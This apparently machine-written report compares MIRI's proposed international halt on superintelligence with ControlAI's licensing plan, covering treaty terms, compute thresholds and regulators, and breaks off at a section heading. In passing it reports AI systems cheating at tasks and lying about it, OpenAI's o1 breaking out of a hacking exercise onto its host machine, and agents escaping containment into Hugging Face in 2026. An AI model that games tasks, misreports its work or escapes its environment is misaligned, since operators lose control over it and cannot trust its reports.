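# Winning support for AI restrictions before a disaster: MIRI's halt campaign and ControlAI's A Narrow Path

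## The two campaigns and the question of acting before an incident

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but the leading AI companies are trying to. Prominent AI researchers and some of those companies' chief executives have warned that it could cause human extinction. Two non-profit organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and ControlAI, want governments to prevent anyone from building it. They make their case through a bestselling book, interviews, advertising, meetings with legislators, a draft international agreement and draft bills. Many people who work on AI policy expect governments to impose severe limits only after AI has done visible harm, but MIRI and ControlAI are trying to win those limits sooner.

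### Terms

Campaigners do not all define superintelligence the same way, which matters when drafting a law. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes systems "more intelligent than all of humanity combined", a higher bar than surpassing individual humans. By March 2026, a member of the British parliament who supports ControlAI had submitted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that defined superintelligence by its effects. ControlAI (2026) reports that the definition covers systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". An AI could conceivably meet this definition while being worse than people at many tasks.

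A halt is a stop to AI development beyond a set capability or training scale, meant to last until development can continue safely. Scale is usually measured by counting the arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training, which gives a rough size for an AI model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out MIRI's version of a halt, which would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than ten times that.

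Under licensing, a developer may train or deploy an AI system only with a regulator's prior permission. A developer who satisfies the regulator can go ahead, whereas a halt applies to every developer above a set threshold. A plan can include both, and ControlAI's policies combine a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence with licences for other advanced AI.

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or visibly escapes its operators' control. A warning shot is an incident or other event, short of irreversible catastrophe, that leads governments to act effectively against the larger risk. Many writers use "warning shot" more loosely, for any alarming event whether or not governments respond. The looser use obscures the disputed question of whether an alarming event will lead governments to act, since an event can frighten everybody without changing any law.

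### Why it matters whether a plan needs an incident

*Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments are often reactive by design and struggle to justify regulating an abstract technical risk in advance, even when the expected value of doing so is high. After an incident, advocates can ask officials to respond to a failure that everyone has seen, which requires much less foresight. Pauses, deployment restrictions and mandatory oversight may not be open to discussion until then.

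If that is right, a campaigner's best use of the time before an incident is to prepare drafts and contacts, and spending money now to win over legislators is largely premature. But a plan that needs an incident can also fail if the incident, for whatever reason, doesn't build support for restrictions.

Warning incidents may come too late, or there may be few of them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) treats early warning shots as better because they are easier to control and leave more time to work out what they mean. It also gives a reason to expect fewer of them as AI systems become more capable, whether or not the systems have become safer. An absence of alarming incidents could therefore mean that AI systems are safe, or that they have become competent enough not to fail visibly.

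People may also draw the wrong lesson from an incident. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives MIRI's view that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots", because humanity has essentially lost once a hostile one exists. Any survivable disaster would almost have to come from a much weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies might say that the danger had always been bad users, and that companies must now hurry to build a better AI for pandemic defence. If the terrorist had first tricked the AI out of its safeguards, they might say that a more intelligent AI would have noticed the trick.

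*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a more formal argument about the companies and states in the race. It models each competitor as choosing between leading and following, and looks for the point at which the two are worth the same. A disaster would harm leader and follower alike, so the harm appears on both sides of that equation and cancels out. A frightening event therefore raises everyone's estimate of the harm but barely changes the pressure to move first, because the runner-up in a winner-takes-all race gets almost nothing. It can even speed up the race if each competitor trusts itself more than its rival to avoid the disaster. The result depends heavily on second place being worth almost nothing, and an event severe enough to make regulators impose liability on developers would change the payoffs. People who expect an incident to bring about restrictions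 are counting on roughly that kind of government action. The model suggests that fear alone will not restrain developers, but it does not predict what legislators would do.

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that people treat a disaster as a warning only if they already understand what it would signify, so the way to make a future incident useful is to convince others now, on present evidence. On this account, persuading people now is useful whether or not an incident occurs. *Warning shots* goes further and doubts that politicians need a disaster before they act. It argues that in most past cases they could wait for one because their own lives were not clearly at stake, whereas AI threatens the powerful along with everyone else. It compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments grasped before any had been detonated. The comparison is awkward for a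 campaign to prevent a technology, because those governments went on to build the bomb.

These ideas have not been tested. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists among its open research questions what might serve as a warning shot, how one leads to useful change, and what the history of comparable events shows. MIRI also accepts that an incident could help it reach its own goal. The *Summary* of its proposed agreement lists "an alarming crisis or near miss" among the developments that might prompt rapid action, along with a groundswell of popular support and a better understanding of the danger among policymakers. The two campaigns are distinctive because they work on public support and policymakers' understanding without waiting for a crisis.

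### MIRI and ControlAI

MIRI is much older than ControlAI. From 2000 to about 2022 it worked mainly on technical research into how to build smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe. It then turned to warning about the race to build such AI. Malo Bourgon is its chief executive and Nate Soares its president. Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI organised its public work in 2025 around the book, with a communications staff of about seven, including Soares and Yudkowsky. A separate Technical Governance Team studies how states could verify and enforce a halt, and drafted the example agreement (the Agreement).

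MIRI's money comes from donors, and lately from a few large ones. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, and its median projection for 2026 was $8 million. It did not know how many of its past funders would also pay for communications and governance work. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, which raised $3.4 million against a target of $6 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). About 350 donors gave $1.8 million of that, 62% of it from people who had given before, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, matched $1.6 million. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor added $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. The book cost MIRI far more to produce and promote than it earned.

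Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI in October 2023 and runs it. In its first months it ran three campaigns, one of them against deepfakes, and since the end of 2024 it has worked exclusively on extinction risk from superintelligence. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour explain in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that ControlAI narrowed its focus because people who vaguely dislike AI, or fear it for assorted reasons, will settle for half-measures that leave the development of superintelligence untouched. ControlAI has done advocacy from the start, whereas MIRI took it up after two decades of research.

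ControlAI had fewer than 15 staff in 2025. According to its *About Us* page, it is a private company limited by guarantee in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a type of non-profit that has wide freedom to lobby but whose donors get no tax deduction. The budget appeal by Miotti and colleagues names no current funders. It seeks about $50 million a year, roughly six times MIRI's projected spending for 2026, from major donors, philanthropic institutions, and individuals considering $100,000 or more; ControlAI has no arrangements for smaller gifts. Miotti and colleagues estimate the chance of winning an international ban at roughly 10% with that budget and about 30% with $500 million, but say these figures are mostly gut feeling.

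### The sequence of events

- October 2024: ControlAI publishes *A Narrow Path*, a plan in three phases, the first of which aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years.
- December 2024: ControlAI begins approaching UK parliamentarians without prior introduction, offering briefings on extinction risk and asking each for public support.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
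- November 2025: MIRI's Technical Governance Team publishes the Agreement, framed as a deal between the United States and China that other countries would join later.
- Summer 2026: AI agents escape their operators' control in a series of incidents. In the best known, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents breaks out of containment and into the AI company Hugging Face.

The support the campaigns had won by June 2026, before that summer's incidents, came mostly from argument. It includes the 125 signatures from UK parliamentarians that ControlAI reported on 5 May, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an outside evaluation. It also includes an October 2025 open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, whose signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. After July, the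 effects of argument and of shock at the incidents are mixed together, and nobody can say with confidence how much each contributed to a later success.

The events of September 2026 show the difficulty. On the 8th, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a UK bill to prohibit superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported the same day on bills in both Britain and the United States, amid growing fear that powerful systems could escape human control. Around then, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that the people building superintelligence think it may wipe out humanity by the end of 2030. Within three days, more than 70 parliamentarians had called on the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt the bill. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, credits Coxon's warning with waking lawmakers up and places the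 agents' break-in behind it as the event of the summer. Coxon's resignation was not an incident, since no AI system did anything. The bill came from ControlAI's campaign, which was drafting UK legislation well before the summer.

People also disagree about whether the awaited shock has come. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot", which implies that there has already been one. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that the British government told the 70 parliamentarians a ban is not the right approach. If an event must lead to effective action to count as a warning shot, nothing that summer had counted as one in Britain by mid-September.

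### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about whether persuasion wins supporters without an incident. ControlAI is confident that it does. Miotti and colleagues call a lack of basic awareness the main bottleneck. They say that most of the lawmakers they meet have never heard anyone explain the extinction risk, and that a single honest conversation is often enough. ControlAI reports that about one in two of the UK lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign. These lawmakers support a short statement on extinction risk that asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which is much less than a ban.

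Supporters then have to get a law passed. ControlAI's theory of change is that executive branches seldom take bold positions alone and mostly follow colleagues, family, news, parliament and polls. If enough of these favor a ban, it can become a national priority. The conditions behind the 10% estimate are still far off. Superintelligence would have to become one of the ten most salient issues in the United States and in two or three other major countries, and the resulting ban would need either China's participation or a coalition strong enough to deter countries that stayed out. MIRI is also cautious about this step. Members of Congress have told it that the book influenced their thinking, but it says that how much of this will lead to action remains to be seen.

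The Agreement would also take time to reach, because MIRI expects states to work up to it in stages. In the path it sketches, the United States and China first promise not to use AI for such purposes as attacks on critical infrastructure, then open secure channels and notify each other of large training runs, and only afterwards negotiate limits that each can verify. Every stage takes diplomacy, and several need verification methods that researchers have yet to develop. On the timetable in Coxon's warning, governments would have about four years to complete the process. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away can regard it as ordinary treaty-making.

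## MIRI's case for a halt agreed in advance

MIRI's case for a halt depends on how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone, and on the fact that no country could escape the danger by holding back alone. MIRI does not claim to know when anyone will build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques would cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues ask readers of the Agreement to accept much less. They write that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%, and argue that even this is far too high. Nuclear regulators impose strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

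Experts' estimates of the risk vary widely. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most gave a lower figure. But Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, and Yoshua Bengio, the most cited living scientist, has said 20%.

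The danger comes from how developers make AI. They use an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well, rather than writing its goals line by line. Nobody can read the weights well enough to predict what the system will do in a new situation. Getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend is called alignment, and developers still fail at easy versions of it. Users can trick models into ignoring their safeguards, and some models cheat at tasks and lie about it. When a weak system fails like this, its developers can try again. MIRI expects the hardest failures to appear only in systems capable enough to prevent a second attempt.

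The comparison with nuclear safety leaves out the benefits of AI. Other sources of electricity can replace a power station, but an optimist may expect advanced AI to save or improve a vast number of lives. One reader who commented on MIRI's 2024 communications strategy put the chance of extinction this century below 20% and still opposed a shutdown, because they expected AI to be very good for people now alive. Such a reader could accept the 10% figure and reject the conclusion. MIRI answers that a halt only postpones the benefits, since it wants humanity to build smarter-than-human systems once somebody knows how to do it safely. This answer is weaker for people who would die during the halt, because they would miss those benefits.

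If the danger is this large, a halt has to cover the whole world, because no country can avoid the danger by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but left everyone else free to continue, they might gain a couple of years.

MIRI also claims that leaders who understood the danger would act on it. This prediction has the least evidence behind it. Scher and colleagues say that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and that the political will does not yet exist. They kept that admission in the conference version, published in July 2026. They want a text ready so that governments do not have to start from nothing once their leaders are alarmed.

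### How the Agreement works

The Agreement defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that, so the rules limit things they can count, mainly calculations and computer chips. The rules treat anyone who exceeds these limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence.

The United States and China would be the first two members of an executive council, which could act only if both agreed. Each could also veto the decisions of a technical body that would set detailed rules and coordinate inspections. In an emergency the head of that body could lower a training limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other countries would accept the same rules but have no vote on the council unless it admitted them.

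New training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and either side could refuse. The developer would have to disclose its code and training data and use only techniques from an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Below 10²² FLOP, a developer could go ahead without telling anyone. The technical body could make exceptions for activities it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

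FLOP is a crude measure of what an AI can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the upper limit slightly below the scale of models that were near the state of the art in August 2025, because better algorithms keep making models of a given size more capable.

Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can look for. The Agreement measures computing power against the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility open to monitoring. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence and whistleblowers. Owners would keep their clusters,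 though some would have to move small ones into larger data centres and use them remotely.

Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility. This looks feasible because so few companies can make the chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories worldwide produce the main processors for AI chips.

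People could keep using existing AI models, so inspectors would need to distinguish running a model from training one. Chips exchange much more data during training, at least with the methods of 2025, so slow connections between groups of chips could make training impractical while still allowing models to run. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, or rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

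The Agreement also restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and the design of better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. To catch violations, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced systems.

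Countries would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council against a government or company that broke the rules. If these failed, or there was no time for them, a party to the Agreement could sabotage the project through hacking, seize its chips or destroy its data centre by military force. It could do this even to a country that had never signed. It would need credible evidence, and would have to keep its response proportionate and publicly state the conditions for stopping. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action. A country could leave the Agreement with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters first, and it could still face attack if it then pursued superintelligence.

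The halt has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think it could last for decades. They suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have years of demonstrated success and broadly agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. Because the council acts by consensus, either the American or the Chinese government could block any relaxation of the halt, but neither could stop the other from withdrawing.

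### Three training runs under the rules

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The table compares a new run of that size with two smaller, invented ones. The last column shows how long each would take on 16 H100s, the largest cluster anyone could keep outside monitored facilities. These times are scaled up from an estimate by Scher and colleagues that such a cluster needs 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP.

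| New training run | Scale in FLOP | Treatment under the Agreement | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 5 × 10²¹ | No report or approval needed | 3.7 days |
| Medium-sized model | 3 × 10²³ | Needs American and Chinese approval, then monitoring | 7 months |
| Model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | Banned | 8 years |

The limit on chips strongly supports the ban on the largest training runs, because nobody is likely to spend eight years secretly training a model that would have been near the frontier in 2025. It gives much less protection against medium-sized runs, which a developer could finish in seven months without owning a cluster that had to be declared. Inspectors would depend on whistleblowers or intelligence to find those runs.

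DeepSeek has already released DeepSeek-R1's weights for anyone to download. The Agreement would let people keep using the model, since no government could recall every copy. Any further training would count as post-training, which has a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP, or one-fortieth of what DeepSeek-R1 originally took. At peak speed, 16 H100s could reach that limit in 73 days and twice that in five months. Illegally modifying an existing model is therefore easier to hide than illegally training a new one that is equally powerful. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, many openly released.

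### How the book's draft treaty differs

The Agreement shares most of its wording with *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both have the same training limits and the same 16-chip limit, which is twice the number the book calls clearly safe. Their provisions on military action are almost identical.

The biggest difference is who decides. The book's draft would create an international agency under a council of 15 countries, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others elected by all the member states. Most decisions would need only a majority. The drafters wanted to show what controls might look like if leaders around the world recognised the danger together. The Agreement needs only two governments to begin, and neither would have to accept being outvoted.

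The book's draft is more lenient than the Agreement on medium-sized training runs. A developer would report the run and could start it if the agency had not replied within 30 days, although the agency could extend the deadline. The draft is stricter about research, and would restrict any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier AI, as well as all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The Agreement covers other kinds of AI only where the work would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine inspections. The book's draft would also let officials monitor researchers' whereabouts, while the Agreement mentions only their employment.

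### Why MIRI would not wait and pause later

MIRI's first objection to delaying a halt until AI becomes dangerous is that governments would not know when that was, even if they watched development closely. Scher compares this to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the sensible thing is to brake now because the driver knows the edge is getting closer but cannot see it.

Stopping late would also be harder. As long as no existing model is dangerous, inspectors can focus on new training and let people run the models they already have. Once a model that could cause a catastrophe exists, governments must also control who runs it and for what purpose, which takes far more intrusive monitoring. A model that could do AI research would be especially hard to contain, because it might discover better algorithms that made the limits on hardware ineffective. Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025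 that existing models were not obviously capable of this. By their reasoning, governments signing the Agreement now would have to check whether that is still true.

Every year of delay leaves more AI chips for inspectors to find, in more places. Scher and colleagues doubt that any government has yet built a large secret AI facility, but they warn that this may change as governments recognise how superintelligence could affect their power.

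The fog comparison is a reason to stop early, but it cannot be used to work out how early, since it would have applied just as well to the far weaker AI of several years ago. The 10²⁴ FLOP threshold is a cautious guess about where to draw the line. The point about trained models is stronger because it holds wherever the danger begins. A government can forbid a training run before it starts but cannot reliably delete a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

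MIRI has also asked for less than an immediate halt. In 2024, it urged governments and AI companies to build an "off-switch", meaning the international controls and procedures they would need to stop dangerous development later. Finding chips and developing inspection methods would be useful whenever a halt began. But in notes to the draft treaty for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the drafters advise against merely preserving the option to stop, because they think the situation is already out of control. MIRI's governance team still works on smaller steps, including a staged version of the Agreement, for governments that want them.

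People who expect AI to help solve alignment may want a much shorter halt. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they would not count on it being enough. Early systems may be too weak to solve alignment, and a system strong enough might already be too dangerous to trust with the work.

### Whether a treaty could deliver what the book asks

The book argues that nobody anywhere should build superintelligence with current methods. Arms-control treaties have not met that standard. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and built them too. The world survived these failures, but Scher and colleagues, who cite all four countries themselves, consider a single superintelligence built outside the Agreement comparable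 in danger to a mass exchange of nuclear weapons.

They reply that AI depends on equipment that is hard to hide. Intelligence services can find a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips from its size and power consumption, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect detection to be quite difficult. Scher says methods for checking what chips are doing are still at an early stage of research, and he calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. Chips that could securely report their own activity might take another two to five years to develop. Until then, human inspectors would need continuous access.

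The Agreement would also leave most AI chips in place, so a country that decided to break the rules could move quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to respond. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version to preserve the benefits of existing AI and make the terms easier to accept, and they concede that they may not have struck the best balance.

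The two-member council also lets China and the United States each block inspections of suspected secret sites on their own territory, because an inspection needs the council's consent. The other country would then have to rely on its own spies and, as a last resort, on force. A threat to bomb a data centre might deter a small country, but China and the United States matter most and both have nuclear weapons, so threatening either would risk a war that could itself be catastrophic.

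The Agreement would be much easier to enforce among leaders who believed the book. Scher points out that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builders too. A leader convinced of that has no reason to cheat. But a leader who puts the chance of extinction at 10% also sees a 90% chance of surviving, perhaps with unrivalled power. A 10% risk may be enough to persuade that leader to sign, but the leader would still have a strong temptation to build superintelligence in secret, or reason to suspect that a rival is doing so.

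Critics also worry that the means of enforcing a halt would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues agree that officials could abuse powers to centralise AI infrastructure, monitor training and track researchers. They answer that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of it. This reply should appeal most to those who think alignment will succeed. MIRI considers an aligned superintelligence unlikely on the present course, so for MIRI the more relevant comparison is between the risk of abuse and the risk of extinction. As safeguards, Scher and colleagues propose narrowly defined powers, transparency and shared international control. The Agreement would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

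MIRI accepts that bans on research are controversial and usually a bad idea, but argues that this one is necessary in practice, because AI improves through both more computing power and better algorithms, and limiting only one would let progress continue through the other. It cites as precedents a 1946 American law that made information about atomic weapons secret by default, even when private citizens produced it, and a 1975 agreement among biologists not to perform certain dangerous experiments with DNA. But the courts never settled whether the American law violates freedom of speech, and a handful of people exploring a new kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to detect than a weapons programme.

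### Speaking bluntly about extinction

The Agreement depends on leaders taking the danger seriously, and MIRI's public campaign is meant to convince them to do so. In 2024, MIRI announced that its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Legislators normally compromise, and MIRI feared that they would weaken any ordinary bill until it was useless. It concluded that they would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

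MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their staff. Some of them lacked the background to judge its claims and turned to others for advice, so MIRI also wanted to convince policy advisers, especially those with national security experience. It addressed the general public because elected politicians want to please their voters. It also wanted to reach technical readers, who could test its arguments properly and were already its most committed advocates.

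MIRI declined advice to be more diplomatic, partly because many other organisations were already taking that approach, including some whose staff privately agreed with MIRI but said something milder in public. MIRI also believed that audiences recognise political manoeuvring and have become numb to it. Its most important reason was that it was asking for an industry to be shut down, and a listener who has heard only about modest risks has no reason to support that. MIRI accepted that it might lose some invitations in the short term by being blunt.

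The book came out of this strategy. MIRI planned a short book for general readers, with a detailed online reference for the complications it would have to leave out. Interviews and social media would bring people to the book and keep reminding them of its message. MIRI relied almost entirely on argument. It chose not to organise protests, which it thought others could do better, and it did not concentrate on demonstrating frightening AI abilities, because it believed that by the time anyone could demonstrate the most worrying ones it would be too late.

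Some campaigners prefer to talk about job losses, deepfakes or terrorists using chatbots, hoping that concern about these will lead to limits on superintelligence. Soares argues in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that this is dishonest and that listeners tend to notice. Advocates often argue badly for concerns they consider secondary, and they seem confused or evasive. Even success would not help much, because a law on deepfakes leaves companies free to build superintelligence. He also thinks there may be too little time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to unfamiliar ones.

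Soares adds that the softer approach is probably unnecessary. He describes dinners at which people worried about AI raised the subject of terrorism, and an elected official replied that he was much more afraid of AI improving itself and wiping out humanity, possibly within three years. Such stories show that some officials already have greater fears than the ones advocates raise with them, but not how common those officials are, since politicians who attend dinners about AI risk are more likely than most to be worried about it. Soares also says that softer messages have sometimes backfired, but he gives no examples. He acknowledges that the officials who agree with him cannot solve the problem unless far more of their colleagues, in the United States and abroad, get involved.

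## ControlAI's case for licensing and direct briefings

ControlAI shares MIRI's view of the danger, but it wants countries to start passing laws before they have agreed on a treaty. In *A Narrow Path*, its staff assume that AI could cause human extinction and work out what governments would have to do to prevent that for at least 20 years. They also want countries to achieve this together, because they see dangers in one power imposing it on the others.

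The plan has three phases. In Phase 0, which ControlAI calls Safety, countries set up regulators and pass laws to stop anyone from building superintelligence. In Phase 1, Stability, they create international institutions so that those laws hold despite rivalry between states and rogue developers' attempts to evade them. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists learn how to build powerful AI that people can control.

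Miotti explained the choice of 20 years in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a Future of Life Institute Podcast interview about the newly published plan. He said that setting a fixed number forced ControlAI to check whether its measures would together hold for that long, which would be impossible with a vague aim of reducing risk. Governments are also slow, and building new institutions and a new science tends to take longer than people expect. ControlAI thought in 2024 that superintelligence might be 3 to 15 years away, so on its shortest estimate Phase 0 would have to be in force by late 2027.

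During those 20 years, companies could continue to develop most kinds of AI. Miotti expects that even without superintelligence, AI would automate the vast majority of labour if progress continued at its 2024 pace, and would transform education and work within five to ten years. The plan is easier to accept than a general halt because people would still get many of these benefits. But it is also harder to enforce, because regulators would have to distinguish an AI that can do most people's jobs from one that surpasses people at general tasks, and stop developers somewhere in between.

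### What Phase 0 would prohibit

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* is a short brief for British legislators on measures a country could adopt immediately. ControlAI has also written an American version and one for any other country. All three would ban AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, AI that improves other AI, AI that breaks out of its environment, and AI whose developer cannot make a convincing argument that it is safe. The last three bans protect the limit on intelligence, since an AI that could improve itself or leave its computer could escape any limit a regulator had set.

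ControlAI coined the term "found systems" to define its ban on AI improving AI. The term covers AI that developers find through mathematical optimisation instead of writing it themselves, such as the models behind ChatGPT. The ban would stop one found system from improving another, because the improvements could come too fast for people to keep up. People could still improve AI themselves. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that Nvidia could still use AI to design chips and an AI company could use it to transcribe meetings, but OpenAI could not use GPT-4 to help considerably in developing GPT-5.

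Many real cases fall between transcribing a meeting and designing the next model. Miotti acknowledged that in 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI were already using their models to speed up their engineers, and he was content to let courts decide the hard cases. In its British brief, ControlAI wrote more broadly that AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems", particularly those that people did not write directly. Taken literally, this would cover an engineer who accepts one line of suggested code. A legislator would have to choose between that wording, which would disrupt how every AI company works, and Miotti's narrower version, which companies could argue about for years.

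By the time the plan appeared, an AI model had already done, on a small scale, what the rule against breaking out was meant to prevent. OpenAI had been testing its o1 model on a hacking exercise that, because of a fault, could not be solved as intended. The model gained access to the virtual machine that hosted the exercise, started a new environment and solved the exercise there. It crossed one barrier but did not leave the server. Miotti had thought something like this could happen quite soon, but not that soon.

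Companies don't want their systems to escape either, but Miotti still wants the rule in law because an AI with free access to other systems is also more useful, and companies under pressure from competitors will be tempted to allow it. The regulator could therefore forbid an AI from using outside networks even when its developer had given permission. The British version requires that an AI not escape, while ControlAI's version for other countries requires that it not be able to. This difference could matter in court, because a developer would break the British rule only once an AI had got out. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 would have breached either version.

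ControlAI's most demanding rule is against what it calls unbounded AI. Before developing or deploying an AI, a company would need a safety case, a robust argument that the AI will not use certain dangerous capabilities. Miotti compares this to engineers calculating how many cars a bridge can carry before they build it. Some AI developers can already make a similar argument. For example, a system that has learned only from pictures of tumours, and has no way to run code, is very unlikely to hack anything. AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, is far more powerful but still confined to one subject.

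A developer of a general-purpose model has a much harder task. Miotti suggests that it might leave all chemistry out of the training data or find a way to inspect the model's internal workings, but he would let companies choose their own methods. He thinks developers could in principle set reliable bounds on general systems, but said in 2024 that nobody had done it. The plan's effect therefore depends on what evidence a regulator would accept. If it insisted on the standard engineers apply to bridges, it would have to refuse every leading general-purpose model, and licensing would amount to a halt. If it accepted good test results and a promise to monitor the model, most companies could carry on much as before.

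ControlAI misworded this rule in the American version. It wrote that developers should not deploy an AI unless they "cannot" make a robust safety case, which is the opposite of what it meant.

### Who would need a licence

The brief proposes three kinds of licence. It measures training in total FLOP, as MIRI's Agreement does, and data centres in FLOP per second.

| Licence | Who would need it | Main conditions |
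|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | A detailed plan for reducing risks, including how to shut the system down |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres running above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | Tracking hardware and checking who the customers are |
| Application | Developers building on a licensed model | Keeping any changes within the safety rules, with automatic approval if they add no significant capability |

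These thresholds are much looser than MIRI's. ControlAI would require a compute licence starting at roughly 100 H100 chips, about six times the largest cluster that the Agreement would leave outside monitored facilities. It would require a training licence starting at ten times the scale at which the Agreement bans new training altogether. The Agreement would prohibit a company from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, but ControlAI's rules would let it do so without a training licence. A cluster just below the compute threshold could train such a model in about 15 months at full speed, so the company might not need a compute licence either.

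The two thresholds do work well together for larger models. A data centre at the compute threshold would take more than three years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, so nobody is likely to train a model that needs a licence in a data centre that doesn't need one.

Miotti accepts that FLOP is only a rough proxy for intelligence. Developers can also improve a model by using better algorithms or by letting it do more computation when it answers a question, as OpenAI did with o1. The prohibitions would therefore apply to models of every size, and the regulator could change the thresholds. However, the regulator would have little reason to look at a small developer until something had gone wrong.

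In Britain the regulator would be the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI but has no power to stop a company. ControlAI wants Parliament to make it independent and give it that power. A new AI Security Board, advised by a group of scientists, would set the thresholds and could order a company to shut down a model. ControlAI points out that the government had already promised to establish AISI in law, so Parliament would not have to create a regulator from scratch.

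The American regulator would look more like the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees financial markets. The president would nominate its commissioners, split roughly equally between the two parties, and the Senate would confirm them. ControlAI suggests placing the regulator outside the Department of Commerce but is open to other arrangements. It rules out the Department of Defense and intelligence agencies because they would have legal difficulty dealing with American companies. Fees from AI companies could fund the regulator, as drug companies' fees help fund the Food and Drug Administration. That would give it a dependable income, but also some reason to keep its licence-holders in business.

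### One developer's application

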